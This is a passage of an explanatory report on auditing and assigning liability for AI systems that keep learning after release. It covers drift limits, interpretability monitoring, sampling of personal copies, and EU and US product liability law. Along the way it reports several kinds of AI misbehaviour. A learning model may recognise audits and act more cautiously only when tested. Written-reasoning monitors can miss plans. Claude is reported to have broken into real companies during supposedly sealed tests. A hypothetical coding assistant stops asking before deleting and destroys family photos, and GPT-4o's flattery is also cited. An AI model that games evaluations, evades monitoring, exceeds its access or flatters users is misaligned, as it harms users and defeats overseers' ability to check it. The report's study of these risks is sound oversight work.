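The most practical alternative is to test the system fully after every learning step, as researchers do with programs that learn a few well-defined tasks. A general-purpose system that learns separately for each user would have too many tasks and too many copies to test this way. Full testing is more practical for a central loop like Cursor's, where every customer gets the same version and the company can test each version before release.

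### Four proposals for regulators

In his article on CodeBot for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez suggests four responses to systems that learn after release, but he describes none of them as fully developed.

**Limits on drift.** A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and exceeding that limit would automatically trigger new tests. This is the most workable of the four if the limit applies to a specific behaviour, such as refusing malware requests, as in the single-behaviour plans discussed earlier. A developer can easily calculate how far the weights have moved, but can't tell from that figure which behaviour has changed. A regulator could add such a limit to existing duties, for example by treating a breach as grounds for an updated risk report under Measure 7.6 of the EU's code of practice.

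The test must also cover the settings that customers use. An auditor who tested Jerry Kaplan's fine-tuned Qwen models only with reasoning on could have missed the change that appeared when Kaplan turned reasoning off.

Barez would also require developers to keep detailed logs of what a model learned after release. Investigators could use these to trace a fault to the feedback that caused it. But a log of training data may not show what the model learned from it. OpenAI had its own training records and still needed an investigation to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins.

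Logs also take up space. If each user's adapter has 20 million weights of two bytes each, one copy takes 40 megabytes, and saving a million users' adapters every day would take 40 terabytes a day. A company that can reproduce every calculation could store less by keeping only the inputs and the exact update procedure, then reconstructing an adapter when someone needs to examine it.

**Separation of stable and learning parts.** Under this approach, the parts responsible for safe behaviour would stay fixed while the rest of the system learned. Current models have no separate safety component. Even freezing the few neurons that Li and colleagues linked to refusals might not preserve that behaviour, because learning in earlier parts of the network could change the signals that reach those neurons. Developers can already put a separate, frozen filter around a model that learns. The model's learning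 will not change the filter, but the model may develop new kinds of harmful output that the filter misses.

Barez's fourth idea is continuous certification, in which regulators watch a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. A model updated every five hours could go through 1,752 versions between annual audits like the one Illinois will require. Continuous certification would cover those versions, but it would need a permanent connection to the company's systems and staff who can interpret the results. It would also need a rule for what happens when the results get worse, because otherwise the regulator would only learn of problems sooner.

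### When the test becomes a lesson

A system that learns from its users may also learn from its auditors. Barez warns that it could come to recognise formal, systematic questions and respond to them more cautiously. The auditor would then measure how CodeBot behaves during audits rather than in ordinary use. Chan raises the same concern in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* and notes that the risk is greatest when the system learns from implicit feedback, because it then learns from the test itself.

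How much a test changes a system depends on how the system learns. For a heavily used central model like Cursor's Tab, 1,140 test prompts would be a negligible share of the data it learns from. But a personal copy of CodeBot might handle 50 requests a day, so the same test would equal about 23 days of normal use and could change the copy more than its owner does.

The obvious solution is to test a copy of the system with learning switched off, then delete the copy. This prevents the system from learning from the test, but usually only the company can do it. An outsider who sends questions to the live service cannot tell whether it is learning from them. A copy can still recognise a test if earlier training has taught it what tests look like, so auditors need to change their questions and make some resemble ordinary use.

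Chan points to metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats equivalent cases alike. For example, CodeBot should refuse to write a certain piece of malware whether the user wants it in Python or Rust. An auditor can generate many such pairs without knowing the correct answer to each, which helps when the facts change over time. But a CodeBot that wrote the malware in both languages would pass, so the method can only supplement a test of refusals. Chan says nobody has yet applied it to systems that keep learning.

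### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers it computes internally. An auditor could use their methods to check whether the mechanism behind refusals is still intact, as well as counting refusals.

With the refusal direction described earlier, a model refuses a request if its score, *h* · *r*, is above a threshold of 4. Suppose a fixed set of harmful requests scored 5 on average when CodeBot went on sale and 4.3 three months later. If every request still scores above 4, CodeBot refuses them all and an ordinary test finds nothing wrong, but the internal scores show that the average margin has fallen from 1 to 0.3. Barez adds that an auditor could check a few dozen internal features instead of thousands of prompts, and could do so after every batch of updates.

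But *r* comes from the original model. If learning rotates the refusal direction, the old *r* may give a low score even though CodeBot refuses as reliably as before, or a high score when it no longer does. The auditor would have to find the direction again after each change and show that it still controls refusals. Barez notes that current methods assume a fixed model and that researchers have no mature way to track such structures as a model learns.

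The need for internal monitoring is growing because models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning could miss a plan that never appears there.

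Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a complete account of how models work to research that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. It already monitors products using tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard, even though the team has full access to the weights and is best placed to make them work. For now, an auditor should run more tests when an internal signal is worrying, but should not accept a reassuring signal as proof of safety.

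### When every user has a different copy

According to Barez, auditors of a learning system would need continuous access to its current weights, the data it learns from and the way it updates, as well as its answers. Most outside assessors get far less than this today, and such access is even harder to arrange when each user has a separate copy.

Testing each of a million copies on 1,140 prompts requires 1.14 billion answers. At the prices Miao and colleagues report for answers of about a word, one round would cost roughly $14,000 to $220,000, and a round every five hours would cost $24 million to $380 million a year. Longer answers would cost more, and someone would have to grade them.

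Testing a random sample takes much less work than testing every copy. If 1% of copies have become dangerous, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor then knows there is a problem, but not which other copies have it. A predictive monitor could help the auditor choose the copies that most need testing, even if its forecasts are only moderately accurate. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend channels for users to report problems, like those for the side effects of medicines. These reports can reveal a pattern across many people when no single case attracts attention.

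Tools that detect model changes from the outside would be less useful here, because personal copies often store what they learn in adapters. Chauvin and colleagues found adapter changes hard to detect with any of the methods they compared. In one small model, a single training step changed the weights about 3,000 times less with an adapter than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Privacy also limits what an auditor can examine. A personal copy of CodeBot may have learned its owner's unpublished code, passwords or medical history, and a test prompt could make it repeat them. Inspecting the weights doesn't remove the risk, since they can retain information that the model no longer gives when asked. The company could run the tests itself and pass on only the scores, but the auditor would then have to trust it to choose the copies fairly and report the results honestly. As a compromise, the auditor could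 choose the copies at random and supply the test program, and the company could run it on duplicates inside its own systems. The auditor would receive scores without names or conversations, and could check the procedure by including its own test accounts.

Official guidance has not yet settled such questions. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues. According to NIST, the report draws on a literature review and three workshops that one of its centres held with practitioners in 2025. The obstacles it covers include cost, privacy, a shortage of experts, detecting drift, and logs scattered across different systems, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. The report proposes categories of monitoring and quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on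 which methods to use.

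## Who is responsible when a system has changed since release?

An audit can show that one customer's copy of a system has become harmful, but it doesn't settle who must compensate the victims. By then, several parties may have shaped that copy. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives an example from insurance, set in a future where models learn from each user.

A developer takes effective precautions to stop its general-purpose model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry and sells it as a specialised tool. An insurance agent uses the tool for some time and unintentionally changes it, so that it starts to discriminate illegally against clients.

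### The agent, the software company and the developer

The agent has the most direct connection to the harm, because the tool did not discriminate until the agent used it. The agent also sees the quotes and hears from clients who think theirs are unfair. But the agent did not intend the result and may not have known it was possible. Suppose the agent often raised the tool's quotes for one district after a run of expensive claims there. This was ordinary work for the agent, but the tool was trained on those changes. If most of the district's residents are Black, the tool may have learned to charge Black clients more.

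The software company adapted a general tool to a particular industry, whose risks and regulations it should know. It may also be able to prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose it could test all its customers' copies for racial bias for $20,000 a year, while its 400 customers would each pay $5,000 for a separate test, or $2 million in total. Legal scholars call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider", and many of them would make that party pay for the harm.

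The developer knows most about the model. If it also built the learning mechanism, it chose to let users change the model, and liability would give it a reason to limit those changes. Its defence is that the model it supplied did not discriminate, and it may never have seen the agent's copy.

Wilf-Townsend sees a wider problem behind the example. The leading AI companies now understand their models best and determine what the models can do, so they are an obvious target for regulation. If models learn from use, some of that control passes to users, who know much less and can rarely run tests. A law that held whoever changed the model liable would then fall mostly on people who do not understand it, while one that held the companies liable would make them responsible for changes they did not make.

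The agent influences what the tool learns, but someone else decides whether it learns, which signals it learns from, and whether to keep an older copy to go back to. If the tool runs on a company's servers, the software company or the developer makes those decisions. Wilf-Townsend notes that models might learn on users' computers, which would shift control much further toward users. As long as companies host the models, there is a good case for placing most of the liability on whoever runs the learning mechanism, though the agent should still answer for ignoring complaints.

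The case is easier when a user deliberately trains a model to break the law, and Wilf-Townsend thinks such a user should bear some responsibility. But the user may be hard to find or too poor to pay damages, so victims would still have reason to sue the company that made the model easy to change.

### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, answers some of these questions. It replaces a 1985 directive and requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage from defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It counts software as a product.

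The directive covers products first put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The date is easy to establish for an ordinary machine but harder for an online service that launched in 2025 and has been learning ever since. One of the directive's recitals treats a substantial modification through continuous learning as a new release on the day it happens.

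The directive takes effect through national laws, which the member states must have in force by 9 December. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot use the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

The insurance client could not use the directive anywhere, because it does not cover an unfairly high quote. It covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, and it excludes property and data used only for work. The client would have to rely on the EU's law against racial discrimination, which applies to services such as insurance and covers unintentional discrimination. Once the client shows facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it. But such a claim is mainly against the business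 that sold the insurance, so the developer and the software company could avoid liability. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to get evidence for claims outside product law, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Another example shows how the new directive treats learning. Suppose someone uses a personal copy of CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, to tidy up a home computer. At first CodeBot asks before deleting anything. The owner always clicks "yes", so CodeBot learns to stop asking, and three months later it deletes the only copies of the family's photographs.

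The directive covers this loss because the owner did not use the photographs for work. (If CodeBot had only given bad advice, the maker might argue that the harm came from information, which, according to a recital, is not a product.) CodeBot is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. In judging this, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. Another recital states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

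Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they released the product. The maker of a system that learns could use this defence against almost any claim by pointing to a good test result from before the sale. The directive therefore removes the defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it authorises a change or is able to supply updates. CodeBot's maker switched on the learning and can update every copy, so it could not use this defence.

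A company that lets customers download a model and cannot update it afterwards might keep the defence. A claimant could argue that the defect was there from the start, in a design that allowed dangerous behaviour to develop. But the rule still gives companies some reason to give up the control that would let them repair faults in their products.

The manufacturer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that long-term forecasts of a learning system may be impossible, which would support this defence at release. The defence is weaker for the months afterwards, because the directive also covers what was discoverable while the manufacturer still controlled the product. A simple test in the second month would have shown that CodeBot had stopped asking before it deleted files. Member states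 may exclude this defence within certain limits.

Compensation could depend on whose behaviour CodeBot learned from. A court may reduce the payment if the injured person was partly at fault, and the manufacturer would argue that the owner was, for approving deletions without reading them. If CodeBot had instead learned from thousands of other customers, their behaviour could not reduce the payment, because the directive does not let a third party's actions lower the manufacturer's liability.

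Several companies may be liable for the same damage. The maker of a defective component, such as the model inside a product, is liable alongside the product's manufacturer unless the fault lies in the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. The one-third rule for general-purpose models allocates duties under the AI Act, not liability for damage. The injured person can claim the full amount from any liable company without working out how much each contributed, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others.

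### Can existing American law adapt?

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so most claims over defective products depend on state law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, argue that existing law would be more effective than new rules.

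American courts have long experience with products that someone changed after the sale. In 1980, New York's highest court ruled in favour of the maker of a plastic-moulding machine that injured a worker's hand after a factory cut a hole in its safety gate. In 1998, the same court considered a meat grinder whose safety guard a supermarket had removed. It held that the manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about the danger if it could have foreseen the removal.

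Both decisions could apply to the insurance tool. The developer would cite the moulding machine case and argue that it supplied a safe product that others altered. The client would cite the grinder case and have the better argument, because a company that advertises a tool's ability to learn can hardly call learning unforeseeable. Judges could use these ideas to reach a sensible result without creating a legal category for systems that learn. They could also adjust the result as the technology develops, whereas a legislature would have to define such systems now.

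The principle also applies to businesses that use AI. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave them wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Older laws work less well where they require intent. The main federal law against hacking applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. When Claude broke into real companies during tests that were supposed to be sealed off, no person had intended it. A federal law against racial discrimination in contracts also requires intent, which the insurance agent did not have. Some housing and state insurance laws do not require it. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt whether existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough, and that few precedents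 show how careful AI companies have to be.

Judges have so far mostly ruled on whether claims may proceed. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI proceed, including one against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling.

Some cases already depend on what software was running and when. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. In 2024, the judge accepted that Workday could be directly liable as an agent of the employers that used it. That ruling would help a client in the insurance example who wanted to sue the software company. Workday later argued that a group claim by applicants aged 40 and over should not cover people screened with HiredScore, which it had bought after the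 lawsuit began, because HiredScore was a separate product. The judge included them in 2025. A rejected applicant would not normally know which product had processed their application.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns the instructions given to a model as well as its version. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 sued OpenAI over the design of GPT-4o. They also allege that in the year before his death, the company twice loosened its rules for how the model should handle conversations about suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. To decide the second allegation, a court would have to establish which rules applied when and how they affected the model's answers.

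### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed making the developer's responsibility more explicit. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

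The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The sponsors were still asking for comments in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

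Such a rule would suit the Claude break-ins, because "nobody intended it" would no longer be a defence. It would be harder to apply to the insurance tool, because two other parties had changed it. If the developer stayed liable whatever others did, victims would know whom to sue, but the developer might refuse to supply small companies that it could not supervise. If any later change ended the developer's liability, the rule would cover almost no system that learns. A compromise would keep developers liable for changes made through learning features they supplied, and let them recover the money from anyone who removed the limits on those features.

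### Which records a claimant needs

Whichever law applies, a claimant has to show how the system behaved at the time of the harm. Suppose the insurance tool quoted a Black client $1,450, and the client suspects that a white client with the same record would have paid $1,200. If the tool has kept learning since then, testing it now may not show how it produced the quote.

| Record | What it could show | Who probably has it |
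|---|---|---|
| The application and the quote | What went into the tool and what came out | The client and the agent |
| Version number and saved weights | How the tool behaved on that day | Whoever hosts the model |
| System prompt and settings | Whether an instruction raised the price | The software company |
| Stored memory | Whether notes on earlier clients influenced the quote | The software company, and perhaps the agent |
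| Update log | What the tool learned from, and when | Whoever runs the learning mechanism |
| Earlier test results | Whether a company knew of the problem | The developer and the software company |

With all of these, an expert could find out when the bias appeared. The expert would write 500 pairs of applications that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's race, then run them through three saved versions. Suppose the average price gap is $0 in the developer's model, $4 in the tool as the software company released it, and $210 in the agent's copy on the day of the quote. The bias then arose almost entirely during use, and the update log may show which of the agent's corrections caused it. Had the gap already been $190 at release, the software company would be the main suspect. (The expert would run each application several times to average out chance differences.)

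This test can show when the bias arose, but not who should be liable for it. The agent's lawyer could use the same $210 to argue that the software company let the tool learn without checking the results.

The client has only the first of these records. Under the EU directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A claimant who still finds the proof excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is too complex, needs to show only that a defect or its link to the damage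 is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

These rules would help the owner of the deleted photographs a great deal if the records exist. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal, and the directive does not require companies to keep old versions. If CodeBot's maker overwrites the old weights after each update, it cannot hand them over. The owner could still argue that the proof is excessively difficult.

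The AI Act counts pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not pricing for car insurance. It will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs, but possibly for only six months, unless other law requires longer. Under the directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Providers could therefore delete the logs long before the time to sue runs out.

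American courts have strong powers to order disclosure and can punish a party that destroys evidence, but the duty to preserve evidence generally begins only when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the insurance tool updated itself every five hours and the client complained after two months, the tool would have gone through about 288 versions before the duty began. In May 2025, the judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, but the order could not recover conversations that were already gone.

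Claimants are in a better position when they have the machine. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2019, an expert for the victims recovered data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find. In August 2025, a jury held Tesla one-third responsible. Customers who use a hosted AI tool have nothing comparable in their possession.

Companies could narrow this gap by issuing a receipt with each important decision, listing the time, the version and a digital fingerprint of the instructions and memory. The fingerprint would stop a company from presenting a different version in court, but an expert would still need the saved weights to rerun the decision.

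### Whom should preventive rules bind?

Compensation comes only after someone has been harmed. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) see an advantage in liability because it does not require a regulator to predict what will go wrong. But they argue that liability alone is not enough, because companies cannot be sure how courts will rule and it may be hard to identify the liable party. Lawmakers who want to prevent harm must choose whom to regulate and what to require.

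Model-based rules apply to models above some threshold, such as an amount of training compute. They let a regulator concentrate on a few powerful models before anyone uses them. If the developer removes a bias at this stage, every company that builds on the model benefits. Wilf-Townsend objects that a threshold fixed at training becomes less reliable once models can gain abilities while in use, and that there could eventually be at least as many models as users. He writes that this could put an end to the approach.

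The objection is stronger for some risks than for others. An insurance agent's corrections could make a tool discriminate but are unlikely to teach it to design a pathogen, though Wilf-Townsend points out that a pharmaceutical company's use might. Even so, tests of the original model remain more useful for abilities that take a lot of training than for refusals, which a little training or stored experience can weaken.

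Use-based rules apply to an activity, whatever software is involved. A 2021 Colorado law, for example, forbids insurers from using algorithms or outside data in ways that unfairly discriminate by race. It makes no difference to the customer whether the bias was in the original model or learned after release, and a regulator can check the prices without knowing which version set them. Use-based rules are therefore the most robust against later change, which is the best argument for them.

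Use-based rules depend on someone knowing what the system is used for. Coglianese and Crum describe a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and later lets it answer questions about allergies. The software is the same, but a mistake could now kill a customer. General-purpose agents make uses harder to track, because they can take on a regulated task that nobody assigned to them. Use-based rules can also put the main duty on a small business that cannot test its tools.

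Entity-based rules apply to companies, often above a certain size. According to ArcaMax, the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois uses the same figure for its heavier duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that advanced developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. Entity-based rules can cover models that a company uses only internally, and nobody has to decide when an altered model becomes a new one.

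Wilf-Townsend objects that these rules focus on what a company does while developing a model, so they may miss important changes after release. This is a serious problem if the model learns on customers' computers, but much less serious if the developer hosts every copy, because a law could extend the company's duties to the whole time it runs the service. The rules could also miss small companies. The software company in the insurance example might have 40 employees and fall far below any revenue threshold.

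Management-based rules, which Coglianese and Crum favour, specify what a company must do rather than which companies the law covers, so lawmakers can combine them with any of the other approaches. Each company must draw up a plan for finding and controlling its risks, follow it, check the results and revise the plan. The regulator or an outside auditor then reviews the plan and checks whether the company follows it.

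The software company's plan might list racial bias as a risk, require the paired-application test every month, and require learning to pause if the price gap exceeds $10. If clients later reported a problem that the test had missed, the company would have to improve the test. The regulator would not need to understand every model or decide in advance which tests to run. Coglianese and Crum argue that detailed technical instructions would be unrealistic because AI systems and their uses vary so much and a system can change after its creation. A continuing duty is much better suited than a single approval to a system that keeps learning.

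The main danger is that companies produce good documents but take little action. Companies also choose which risks to look for and may overlook one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery. Coglianese and Crum warn that companies can reduce their efforts if regulators stop paying attention, and that regulators will need money and skilled staff to prevent this.

The insurance example suggests combining two rules. A use-based rule would make the insurer responsible for discriminatory prices, and a second rule would require whoever runs the learning mechanism, whatever its size, to manage the changes for as long as the learning continues. Regulators could also limit how developers allow their models to change, a possibility Wilf-Townsend raises.

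This arrangement works only while a company runs the tool. If the agent downloads the model and lets it learn on an office computer, the agent runs the learning mechanism and would take on a duty that few agents could carry out. The software company could include an automatic bias test that stops the learning when prices diverge, but an agent who controls the computer could switch the test off.
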